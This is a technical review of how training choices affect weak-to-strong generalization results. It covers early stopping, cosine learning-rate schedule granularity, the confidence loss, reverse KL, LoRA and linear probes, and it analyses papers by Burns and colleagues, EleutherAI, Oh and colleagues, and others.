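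The stopping rule alone probably explains a small part of the 40-point difference in naive PGR between language tasks and reward modelling. Weak-label stopping added about 5 points to the language score, and even perfect stopping would have added only about 5 points to reward modelling. How much the other factors contribute is unknown, because no published experiment appears to swap the two training recipes, for example by training a language-task student for one epoch with a batch size of 220.

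The ImageNet comparison has the same problem, because the ResNet50 student, which had the higher PGR, also trained for four times as many epochs.

The paper is inconsistent about early stopping on language tasks. According to its appendix, these runs stopped early based on weak labels, but in the section on student-supervisor agreement, Burns and colleagues write that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes despite "not using early stopping". They may have used final checkpoints for that analysis, but they don't say so. The finding doesn't depend heavily on which checkpoints they used, because stopping on weak labels selects for high agreement, and agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modelling, where the appendix and the agreement section are consistent about early stopping. The choice matters more for anyone trying to reproduce the language results,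 because it changes PGR by about 5 points.

The code that Burns and colleagues released for language tasks has no early stopping. By default, it trains for two epochs and sets the interval between evaluations to at least a million steps, so it evaluates each model only once, at the end. Researchers can shorten the interval to see how accuracy changes during training, but the program measures true accuracy on the test set, continues to the last step and still reports the final model. To use weak-label stopping, they have to set aside some weakly labelled examples and write the selection rule themselves. Otherwise, results from the released code differ from those of the paper's recipe in stopping rule as well as in models.

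The image-classification script is more convenient for checking whether agreement with the supervisor continues to rise after true accuracy has peaked, because it records both after every epoch.

### A theorem on early stopping

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student whose training is stopped early can fit the correct weak labels without fitting the wrong ones. The theorem applies to artificial data that resemble an image divided into patches. Each example has two patches with information about the label and one patch of random noise.

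The informative patches contain easy or hard signals. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. Each example contains only easy signals, only hard signals, or one of each. The supervisor is a linear network, so it can't use a hard signal, which can appear with a positive or negative sign for the same label. It learns the easy signals, labels almost every example that has one correctly, and guesses on those with only hard signals. The student has an extra layer whose units can respond separately to the positive and negative versions, so it can classify every example correctly.

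Examples with one easy and one hard signal make the improvement possible. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label them correctly, and the student can also learn the hard signal from those labels. In the researchers' simulation, 40% of examples had only easy signals, 30% had one of each kind and 30% had only hard signals. Out of 100 examples, the supervisor should mislabel about 15, all of them hard-only. Each mixed example contains one hard signal and each hard-only example contains two, so hard signals appear about 60 times with a correct label (30 + 2 × 15) and about 30 times with a wrong one. Early in training, the correct labels therefore influence the student more than the wrong ones.

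According to the theorem, there is then a step at which the student predicts the true label of every training example. It matches all the correct weak labels and contradicts all the wrong ones, and its error on new examples is close to zero. The theorem also limits how late this step can come:

$$T_{\text{stop}} = O\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\,(2p_e+p_b)\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)$$

Here $m$ sets the number of units in the student, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_e$ and $p_b$ are the shares of easy-only and mixed examples, and $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the strength of the easy signals. Halving the learning rate doubles the limit, so a number of epochs that works well at one learning rate may not suit another.

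Oh and colleagues also give an intuitive explanation for why the student might get worse after the stopping point, though the theorem doesn't cover this later training. Once the student classifies the correctly labelled examples with confidence, those examples have little effect on its updates. The mislabelled hard-only examples still produce large losses and begin to dominate the updates for the hard signals, and the student may start to forget what it learned.

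The simulation supports this. The supervisor reached 85.1% accuracy, almost exactly as expected from the shares of the examples. With 20,000 weakly labelled examples, the student became nearly perfect on the test set while it still matched the weak labels about as often as the supervisor was correct. As training continued, it matched more of the weak labels and its test accuracy fell.

The theorem is a limited model of language-model training. The student starts from small random weights, with no pretraining. The theorem also requires that the easy signals be much easier to learn than the hard ones, and that mixed examples outnumber hard-only examples by a sufficiently large factor. The second condition may be stricter than necessary, since the simulation used equal shares of the two types and still produced the effect. The most important limit in practice is that the theorem shows a good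 stopping point exists but gives no way to find it without true labels.

### When longer training need not hurt

Early stopping is not always necessary, because a student can fit every wrong label and still perform well on new examples. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

Oh and colleagues prove that it can happen in the same artificial setting when weak labels are scarcer. The student then fits its labels mainly by memorising the random noise in each example, and the result depends on the ratio

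$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma^4 d}$$

where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ is the strength of the hard signals, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the ratio is above a certain constant, the student also learns the hard signals and its error is low. If it is below a similar constant, the error can't fall below 0.12 times the share of hard-only examples. The supervisor's error is about 0.5 times that share, so this lower limit doesn't rule out some improvement over the supervisor.

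With the simulation's settings, the ratio is about 0.5 for 75 weak labels and 13.5 for 2,000. The student with 75 labels fitted all of them and stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy, while the student with 2,000 ended above the supervisor without early stopping. Long training therefore failed with very few labels, worked with a moderate number and, in the run on 20,000, undid an early success.

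The researchers looked for the same pattern in modified images of handwritten digits. They trained every student for 300 epochs and varied the number of weak labels:

| Weak labels | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Gain | Standard deviation of student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% | −1.44 | 3.95 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% | +2.41 | 1.28 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% | +2.04 | 2.85 |
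| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% | +0.75 | 2.73 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% | +0.69 | 1.22 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests. But each row averages only five runs, and in every row except the second the standard deviation is larger than the gain. The experiment also used a fixed training length, so it doesn't test whether stopping earlier would have helped the students with 2,000 or 2,500 labels.

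Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, obtain a stronger result for a linear student that fits every weak label exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so. Gradient descent starting from zero approaches this solution if it runs indefinitely, so the result covers a student that never stops early. As the number of weak labels grows, the student goes from random guessing to nearly perfect accuracy. This can happen even when the supervisor is barely better than chance and the student could copy it perfectly.

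It works because the student has far more features than examples, and its pretrained features give extra weight to the direction that determines the true label. The student learns what the labels have in common along that direction. It fits the remaining errors with small weights on very many other features, whose effects mostly cancel out on a new example. The proof assumes that the features are normally distributed and that the true direction is among those the student favours. It doesn't establish that a fine-tuned language model meets these conditions, and the falling accuracy curves suggest that many do not.

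Wu and Sahai's results are compatible with those of Oh and colleagues because the two papers study different students. Wu and Sahai's student has fixed features, and training leads it to one particular solution. The student in Oh and colleagues' paper learns its features during training, and can move from a good solution to a worse one as it fits the remaining labels. Oh and colleagues also point out that early stopping is essential in theories where the student trains on the full distribution of weak labels, but that a student with a limited sample may do well without it.

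Even when early stopping helps, one stopping point may not suit everything the student has to learn. Oliveira and Paquette study a student that learns different components of a task at different speeds and picks up the teacher's random errors later. The best time to stop is after the student has learned a component but before it picks up those errors. These times can conflict across components, so the student may miss the largest improvement even though each component would allow it on its own. If the teacher has more than enough capacity to learn every component, a range of stopping times still gives a substantial gain. No stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor if some component is beyond the teacher's capacity.

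A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect to early stopping. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that a student with a suitable penalty can improve faster with scale than its teacher, but the proof doesn't cover early stopping directly. The two methods may not be interchangeable in practice. Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight penalties or from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They had not fully tuned these methods, so better settings might have worked.

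The number of weak labels can also have an effect that looks like early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* identifies one regime in which the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range, and another in which more labels help if the student is large enough. In a one-epoch run, every additional step also brings new labels, so the accuracy curve can't separate the effect of more training from the effect of more labels. Comparing two epochs on 5,000 examples with one epoch on 10,000 would show whether the extra labels matter, since both involve almost the same number of updates. The runs would need matching learning-rate schedules, because a checkpoint halfway through a long run differs from the final checkpoint of a short one.

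## Learning rate and how often its schedule updates

Two students trained on the same weak labels for the same number of updates can score differently if their learning rates differ, because the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Most training programs also lower the rate during a run. Large early updates help the student learn the task quickly, and smaller late updates keep the last few batches from influencing the result too much.

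A learning-rate schedule involves four choices:

- the peak rate, which is the highest rate in the run
- the shape of the decay, such as a straight line or a curve
- the final rate, which may be zero or some fraction of the peak
- the granularity, which is how often the program recalculates the rate, for example after every batch or only after every epoch

In a run of one or two epochs, how often the schedule updates can change the average learning rate as much as deliberately changing the peak rate.

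### The cosine schedule

In a cosine schedule, the rate follows half a wave from its peak down to its final value:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\text{final}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\text{final}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of schedule updates so far and $T$ is the number planned for the whole run. With a final rate of zero, the rate is 85% of the peak after a quarter of the run, 50% halfway and 15% after three-quarters. The OpenAI scripts use the `CosineAnnealingLR` version of this schedule from the machine-learning library PyTorch (*Source code for torch.optim.lr_scheduler*).

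The formula lowers the learning rate smoothly if $t$ counts batches, but only between epochs if $t$ counts epochs. In the second case, a two-epoch run uses the peak rate for the first epoch and half the peak rate for the second, so training ends before the rate reaches zero.

The average rate is easy to work out. When the schedule decays to zero, the program uses the rates for $t = 0$ up to $T-1$. The cosines for these values cancel in pairs (the value a quarter of the way through cancels the one at three-quarters), except for the first, which equals 1. This leaves

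$$\text{average rate} = \eta_{\text{peak}}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2T}\right)$$

With 10,000 weak labels, a batch size of 32 and two epochs, a per-batch schedule has $T = 625$ and an average of 50.1% of the peak. For a per-epoch schedule, $T$ is just the number of epochs:

| Epochs | Average rate, per-batch updates | Average rate, per-epoch updates | Average rate in last epoch, per-batch | Rate in last epoch, per-epoch |
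|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 18% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 52.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Over $E$ epochs, updating the schedule once per epoch instead of every step multiplies the average learning rate by $1 + 1/E$, an increase of 50% for two epochs but only 5% for twenty. In a one-epoch run, such as the reward-modelling runs of Burns and colleagues, a per-epoch schedule would never lower the rate. In a two-epoch run, it would make cosine and straight-line decay identical, since both would use the peak rate in the first epoch and half of it in the second.

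The average learning rate depends on how many times the schedule updates over the whole run. A program that recalculated the rate every ten batches in the 625-batch run would average 50.8% of the starting rate, so it would behave almost like a per-batch schedule.

The final learning rate also affects the average. With per-batch updates, a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of the peak rate averages about 55% of the peak, the same as a ten-epoch run with per-epoch updates and a final rate of zero.

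Mistakes in counting can produce a very different schedule from the intended one. If $T$ is the number of batches but the program updates the rate only once per epoch, the rate barely leaves its peak. If $T$ is the number of epochs but the program updates the rate after every batch, the cosine repeats and the rate swings up and down throughout the run. Setting $T$ to $E-1$ makes a per-epoch schedule reach zero, but the rate is then zero for the whole last epoch, so half the training in a two-epoch run has no effect.

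Written formulas need checking too. The documentation of fairseq, a toolkit for training language and translation models, leaves out the $\pi$ in its cosine formula. With progress running from 0 to 1, the formula as written lowers the learning rate only to 77% of its peak.

### How granularity could change PGR

The OpenAI scripts mostly use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. The learning rate therefore largely determines how far a weight moves in one update, and the sum of the rates over a run is a rough measure of how much training the student has had. If one epoch at the peak rate counts as 1, a two-epoch run with a cosine schedule totals 1 when the rate changes every batch and 1.5 when it changes every epoch. By this measure, the student whose rate changes every epoch gets about 50% more training from the same labels and the same number of weight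 updates.

A simple model shows what this might do to PGR. Suppose that a student which has learned the task but none of the supervisor's mistakes matches the ceiling, and that one which has copied every mistake matches the supervisor. The student learns the task almost immediately and copies the mistakes gradually, so that

$$\text{PGR} = e^{-L/\tau}$$

where $L$ is the total learning rate and $\tau$ is larger when the mistakes are harder to learn. With $\tau = 2$, the two-epoch student has a PGR of 0.61 with per-batch updates and 0.47 with per-epoch updates. For a 20-epoch run with $\tau = 20$, the figures are 0.61 and 0.59. These numbers are invented, but they show that a choice few people would think to report could cost a short run 14 points of PGR while hardly affecting a long one.

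If the peak rate is so low that the student hasn't finished learning the task after two epochs, the additional training should instead raise its accuracy. Whether the additional training raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends on the peak rate and on how quickly the student learns the supervisor's mistakes.

Per-epoch updates also leave a two-epoch student training at half the peak learning rate when it stops. Its final weights therefore depend partly on which examples came last, which adds random variation to the score. Stopping at this rate may also keep the student from fitting fine patterns in the labels. This is a disadvantage in ordinary training, but it could help with weak labels because some of those patterns are the supervisor's mistakes.

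Burns and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. They kept a running average of the student's weights during training, which smooths out the influence of individual batches much as a falling learning rate does, and saw no improvement over the baseline. If noise from the last batches had been a serious problem, averaging should have helped. But they don't give the schedule for these runs, and if the learning rate had already decayed to zero, little noise would have been left to remove.

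### Stopping a long run halfway

With a cosine schedule, changing the planned length also changes the rate at almost every step. At the end of its first epoch, a two-epoch run is at 50% of the peak rate, while a four-epoch run is still at 85%. After two epochs, the students in the two runs have seen the same examples equally often, but their training has been quite different:

| Run, with per-batch updates | Epochs completed | Total learning rate | Rate at the end |
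|---|---|---|---|
| Two-epoch run, finished | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Four-epoch run, stopped halfway | 2 | 1.64 | 50% of peak |
| Four-epoch run, finished | 4 | 2.00 | 0 |

The student that stopped halfway through the four-epoch run has a summed learning rate 64% higher than the student that finished the short run. This is 82% of the sum for all four epochs, so stopping there prevents less training than you would expect from the number of skipped updates.

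In experiments on training length, a student's accuracy may level off in the second half of a run with a cosine learning-rate schedule because its updates have become very small, rather than because it has nothing left to learn. A fall in accuracy during the second half is stronger evidence of overfitting than a plateau, because it happens despite the small updates.

The learning rate schedule also affects the measured benefit of early stopping. Ground-truth stopping may pick a checkpoint where the learning rate is still high, so a run planned to end at that step could have gained more or less than the 15 points of PGR measured on language tasks. Oh and colleagues' theorem on when to stop is similarly limited because it assumes a constant learning rate. For a decaying schedule, the learning rate summed over all steps so far is probably a better guide than the number of steps.

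Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, criticise the reliance on cosine schedules in language-model pretraining because a cosine run of one length can't replace runs of other lengths. They study a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown, a final period in which the rate falls. The constant part doesn't depend on the planned length, so researchers can save copies of the model along the way and run a separate cooldown from each.

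For a weak-to-strong experiment, this would mean training one student at a constant rate, saving it after one, two and four epochs, and giving each copy the same short cooldown. The copies would then differ in how long they trained, but every run would end the same way. Comparing each copy before and after its cooldown would also show the effect of lowering the rate by itself. With weak labels, a cooldown that reduces the loss may not improve the student as it would in pretraining, so researchers have to measure accuracy against the true labels separately.

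How often the schedule updates can also confound comparisons that otherwise look well matched, such as two epochs on 5,000 labels against one epoch on 10,000. With per-batch updates, both students have nearly the same learning rate at every step. With per-epoch updates, the first student would train at an average of 75% of the peak rate and the second at 100%, so a difference between them could come from either the labels or the rate.

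### The AlexNet-to-DINO experiment

The image-classification experiment is a useful example because its code is short and its schedule is easy to check. Each student is a linear probe (a new final layer) on a frozen DINO model, which learned to represent images without labels. Burns and colleagues trained this layer on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on another 10,000.

The paper gives the optimiser (Adam), the learning rate (0.001), the batch size (128) and the number of epochs, but not the learning rate schedule. The released code uses the same optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs, with a cosine schedule that decays to zero and updates after every batch.

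| | ResNet50 student | ViT-B/8 student |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 20 | 5 |
| Updates with the paper's batch size (128) | About 6,250 | About 1,560 |
| Updates in the code (batch size 100) | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Average rate in the code, as a share of the peak | 50% | 50% |
| Average rate if the schedule updated once per epoch | 52.5% | 60% |

The script's `batch_size` option, which defaults to 128, controls only how many images the pretrained models process at once. The final layer trains in batches of 100 regardless of this option, so the student gets 28% more updates than it would with the paper's batch size of 128. The default of 10 epochs matches neither student's setting. The example commands use 20 and 5 epochs.

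The repository's image results differ from the paper's. To explain this, Burns and colleagues offer only their general warning about settings and a note that randomness may affect the image results. Chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The ViT-B/8 student was 2.4 points more accurate with the repository's code, which is more than three standard errors even if the two runs used completely different test images.

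The schedule is one possible cause, along with the batch size and the type of weak label. The code uses soft labels, but the paper doesn't specify the type for this experiment. A change from per-epoch to per-batch updates would affect the five-epoch student more than the twenty-epoch one, and the five-epoch student's PGR did change more (by 0.15, compared with 0.09). But this is weak evidence, since there are only two students and nothing indicates that the original runs used per-epoch updates.

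In *Co-Supervised Learning in Visual Recognition*, Liu and Alahi (2024) built on the OpenAI image code and kept its per-batch cosine schedule, but trained for 20 epochs at a peak rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the original. They also used hard labels, a newer DINO model as the student and a different version of AlexNet as the supervisor, so a comparison with the original results can't isolate the effect of the lower rate. Their analysis script calculates PGR with a fixed ceiling of 74%, so rerunning it with results from a different learning rate wouldn't account for any change in the ceiling caused by that rate.

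### Default learning rates in the language code

Burns and colleagues list the number of epochs and the batch size for their three main tasks, but not the learning rates or schedules. Researchers repeating the language experiments therefore tend to start from the defaults in the released code.

Those defaults are $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the two smallest models, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for everything from GPT-2 Large to Qwen-72B. A comment in the code describes the rates as "not particularly tuned" and says they work reasonably well at a batch size of 32. If someone changes the batch size without choosing a new rate, the newer script shows an error message that says "Learning rates were tuned on batch size 32" and recommends trying several. The message implies more tuning than the comment does, but the comment is safer to rely on.

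The learning rate drops fivefold between GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which complicates comparisons across model sizes. If GPT-2 Large copies fewer of its supervisor's mistakes than GPT-2 Medium does, the cause could be its size or its lower learning rate. Training both models at the same rate wouldn't separate these causes, because larger models often need lower rates. A fair comparison would test several rates for each size. Qwen-72B, the largest model, also uses a different optimiser, Adafactor, to save memory.

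Both language scripts default to a cosine schedule that decays to zero and updates after every batch. The only built-in alternative is a constant rate, which doubles the total learning rate over training if the peak stays the same. The scripts set the cosine schedule explicitly, but the underlying function, `train_and_save_model`, defaults to a constant rate. A researcher who writes a new script around that function and forgets the setting will train every model with twice the total learning rate of the original scripts. The program logs the rate at every step, so checking the log is enough to catch the error.

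The language code also goes through the examples in the same order every epoch, whereas the image code reshuffles them. With a fixed order, how often the schedule updates affects which weak labels have the most influence. In a two-epoch run with per-batch updates, the first example gets rates of 100% and 50% of the peak, totalling 150%, while the last gets about 50% and almost 0%, totalling about 50%. With per-epoch updates, every example gets 150%. The order is random, so per-batch updates shouldn't favour any particular kind of example, but they give some labels three times the weight of others. Later training steps can partly undo earlier ones, so an example's real influence also depends on when it appears.

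The older script has a separate option, `transfer_lr`, for the student's learning rate, which defaults to the ceiling's rate. In the newer script, if a researcher sets a new rate and names the supervisor by its size, the program looks for a supervisor trained at the new rate too. To change only the student's rate and keep the original weak labels, the researcher has to give the location of the saved labels instead of the supervisor's size.

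### Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning

Published weak-to-strong experiments that vary only the learning rate are hard to find, and there appear to be none that vary only how often its schedule updates. Experiments with true labels give some idea of what effect to expect from the peak rate.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with a modified version called DFT, using a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B). To check whether DFT was better only because SFT had a badly chosen learning rate, the researchers trained both at four rates from $1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Both methods did best at the two middle rates and noticeably worse at the lowest and highest, and DFT did better than SFT at all four.

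The result is convincing for the rates tested. DFT beat SFT even at SFT's best rate, so choosing the best rate for each method separately could not have reversed the order. If DFT had led at only one rate, the choice of rate might have explained its advantage. Comparing methods at several learning rates would also be useful for any weak-to-strong method reported to have a higher PGR than naive fine-tuning.

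The lowest rate in that experiment was noticeably too low for both methods, yet it is the same as the OpenAI default for larger models, which shows that a rate can work well in one setup and poorly in another. The default may still suit weak-to-strong students, because the model, task and labels were all different in that experiment. With weak labels, a rate that is too low for the best fit might even give a higher PGR, because the student would copy fewer mistakes.

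The researchers also varied the batch size from 32 to 256 and found only a small, inconsistent effect on accuracy. Larger batches average out more of the noise in each update, so they can act like a lower learning rate. This small effect makes it somewhat less likely that the batch size of 220 in the original reward-modelling experiments explains their low PGR, but the evidence is indirect because students trained on true labels have no supervisor's mistakes to copy.

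### An experiment to isolate granularity

A direct test could use three versions of a two-epoch run. All of them would start from the same pretrained student and use the same weak labels, in the same order, with one fixed ceiling for PGR. The table gives each rate as a multiple of the ordinary peak:

| Run | Peak rate | Schedule updates | Average rate, first epoch | Average rate, second epoch | Total learning rate |
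|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Every batch | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | Every epoch | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 | Every batch | 1.23 | 0.27 | 1.5 |

The difference between A and B is the full effect of granularity. Run C has the same total learning rate as B but decays smoothly. If B and C have similar scores and both differ from A, the total learning rate probably explains the difference. If B differs from C, the timing matters too, although C's higher peak might contribute. A fourth run could follow B's schedule until the last 30 or so updates and then lower the rate to zero. If that removed most of the difference between B and C, the cause would be that B's weights had not settled by the end of training.

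The researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several peak rates, because more training helps a student that is learning too slowly and may harm one that is already copying mistakes. They should also measure how often each student repeats the supervisor's errors on the test set. If B had a lower PGR than A but didn't repeat more of those errors, copying would not explain the difference.

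Training the same three versions on true labels would show whether the effect is specific to weak supervision. If accuracy changed by the same amount, update frequency would be affecting how well the model trains in general. The image code is a convenient place to start because only the final layer has to learn and switching to per-epoch updates takes two lines. One moves the schedule update out of the batch loop, and the other sets $T$ to the number of epochs. A 20-epoch version would also check the code. In a run that long, update frequency changes the average learning rate by only 5%, so a large difference between A and B would probably mean there was a programming error.

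## Loss functions, filtered labels and which weights are trained

Training length and learning rate affect how closely a student fits its weak labels. Altering the loss or dropping some of the labels changes what the student fits, and researchers can also limit which of its weights are trained. Most published methods for raising PGR use one of these approaches. Many also change the amount of training, which may account for part of their gain.

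### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss so that a student could keep its own answer when it disagrees with its supervisor. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the student's probability for "correct" and $f_w(x)$ is the weak label. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The formula is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with a mixed target:

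$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises in a straight line over the first 20% of training, which is 125 updates in a 625-update run. Its final value is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The following table gives the target when the student's hardened prediction is 1:

| Weak label | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
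|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (supervisor agrees) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 (supervisor disagrees) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0 (supervisor is certain) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, even a supervisor that is certain can't move the target to the other side of 50%. With a final value of 0.75, this happens about 83 updates into the run. After that, the weak labels mainly affect how confident the target is. They can still change answers indirectly, because a lower target may push an example below the threshold. But the method is close to training briefly on weak labels and then for a long time on the student's own answers. Stopping a naive student after 83 updates would show how much the second period adds.

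The threshold adapts to each batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions are above it. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest probabilities get a hardened prediction of 1 and the other 16 get 0.

This gives the student information about class balance that the weak labels may not contain. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so about half of the answers were correct. The student in the earlier example gives every correct answer a probability of 45% and every wrong answer 20%. In a balanced batch, the adaptive threshold falls between the two, so every hardened prediction is right.

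If only 20% of the answers were correct, a batch of 32 would contain about 6 correct answers, and the rule would harden at least 10 wrong answers to "correct". For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the proportion of correct answers from the supervisor's predictions. They found that the balancing rule made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but helped significantly in a few cases.

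Median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. The larger students also had a higher $\alpha$, so the trend across student sizes reflects both model size and a stronger loss term. Both methods had the same batch size, maximum number of epochs and stopping rule, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

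### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Its recipe differed from the original in several ways:

| | Burns and colleagues, language tasks | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest student | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
| Trainable weights | All | Small added matrices (LoRA, rank 8) |
| Epochs | 2 | 3 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
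| Early stopping | Accuracy on weak labels | ROC AUC on weak labels |
| Final α | 0.5 or 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Threshold | Median of the batch | Median of the last 32 predictions |
| Metric for PGR | Accuracy | ROC AUC |

EleutherAI trained the supervisor at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and the student at $8 \times 10^{-5}$, both with Adam.

The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for improvement. EleutherAI considers this weak evidence. A paired t-test gave p = .135 and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = .079, both above the usual threshold of .05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the loss had no real effect.

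The confidence loss improved results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the Wilcoxon result implies that the five drops were larger than most of the gains. The confidence loss therefore seems to have helped slightly on many datasets and done more harm on a few. A test that counted only wins and losses would look more convincing (p = .013), because it would treat a tiny gain and a large drop as equally important.

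EleutherAI also tried these changes, with mostly negative results:

- an entropy loss, which uses the student's probabilities without hardening them
- a confidence-window loss, which trains the student only on examples where it is unsure
- two rounds of relabelling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels
- simple classifiers on the student's internal activations, either as a replacement for the student or as a source of new labels
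- filtering out the 10% of examples where such a classifier disagreed most with the weak label

Some of these did better on individual datasets, but none did so consistently. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

### Model size or recipe?

EleutherAI attributes the small effect of the confidence loss to model size. It estimated where its two models would fall on the original graph, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Burns and colleagues had also found little difference between the two losses in that region. The explanation is plausible, but the estimate is rough because model families train on different amounts of data per parameter.

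The measured gain may also depend on the metric. Part of the adaptive threshold's benefit may come from correcting the student's cut-off, which raises accuracy but doesn't affect ROC AUC. Calculating both metrics for the same students would show how much of the benefit comes from this correction.

Lang and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they used accuracy and a student of moderate size, Qwen-14B. They tested several losses, with these PGRs:

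| Supervisor | Dataset | Naive | Confidence loss | Product loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

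With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the student has about 8 times as many parameters, compared with 16 times in EleutherAI's experiment. The confidence loss still added about 0.15 to PGR on two of the three datasets. It can therefore help without a very large student or a very large gap in size, so it is more likely that the training recipe and the metric contributed to EleutherAI's result. But this evidence comes from only three datasets, and with GPT-2 as the supervisor on BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor.

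The product loss, also from Burns and colleagues, multiplies the supervisor's and the student's probabilities for each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch, so it could be easier to adapt to tasks where the model writes text.

Reverse KL is the only one of these losses that beat naive fine-tuning in all six cases, although some of the gains were small. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, using an average weighted by one of them, so the result depends on which one provides the weights. Reverse KL uses the student's probabilities as weights, while minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the version that uses the supervisor's.

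The difference matters most when a confident student meets a label that contradicts it. If the student gives "correct" a probability of 95% and the weak label is 10%, cross-entropy pulls on the student's output with a strength of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. For reverse KL, the corresponding figure is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 \times \left(\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}\right) \approx 0.24$$

A confident student's answer therefore changes more slowly, whether that answer is right or wrong. Reverse KL also changes the labels' total effect on the student over a training run, so a fair comparison would test both losses at several learning rates.

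### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and linear probes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the student. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, and the rank is the length of their short side. For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. A linear probe trains even fewer numbers, since only the new final layer is trained.

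Training fewer weights could help with weak labels if it prevented the student from fitting its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA for this reason and found no improvement at any rank. Training a linear probe first and then all the weights did not help either, nor did weight decay, dropout or weight averaging. Burns and colleagues had not fully tuned any of these methods. They also note that their students were already poor at imitating their supervisors, so such restrictions might be more useful for a model that fits weak labels easily.

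EleutherAI used LoRA throughout and didn't compare it with full fine-tuning, so LoRA's effect on the replication is unknown. The student's learning rate was eight times the OpenAI code's default for large models, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because they apply to different weights.

Linear probes usually lower the ceiling's accuracy as well as the student's. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a large model averaged 82% when fine-tuned on true labels, but only 72% with a linear probe on the original model. If the supervisor scored 65% and a student with a linear probe scored 70%, PGR would be 5/7, or 0.71, against the probe ceiling and 5/17, or 0.29, against the fine-tuned one. The first value reflects only the accuracy a probe loses when trained on weak labels, while the second also reflects the accuracy lost by freezing the model.

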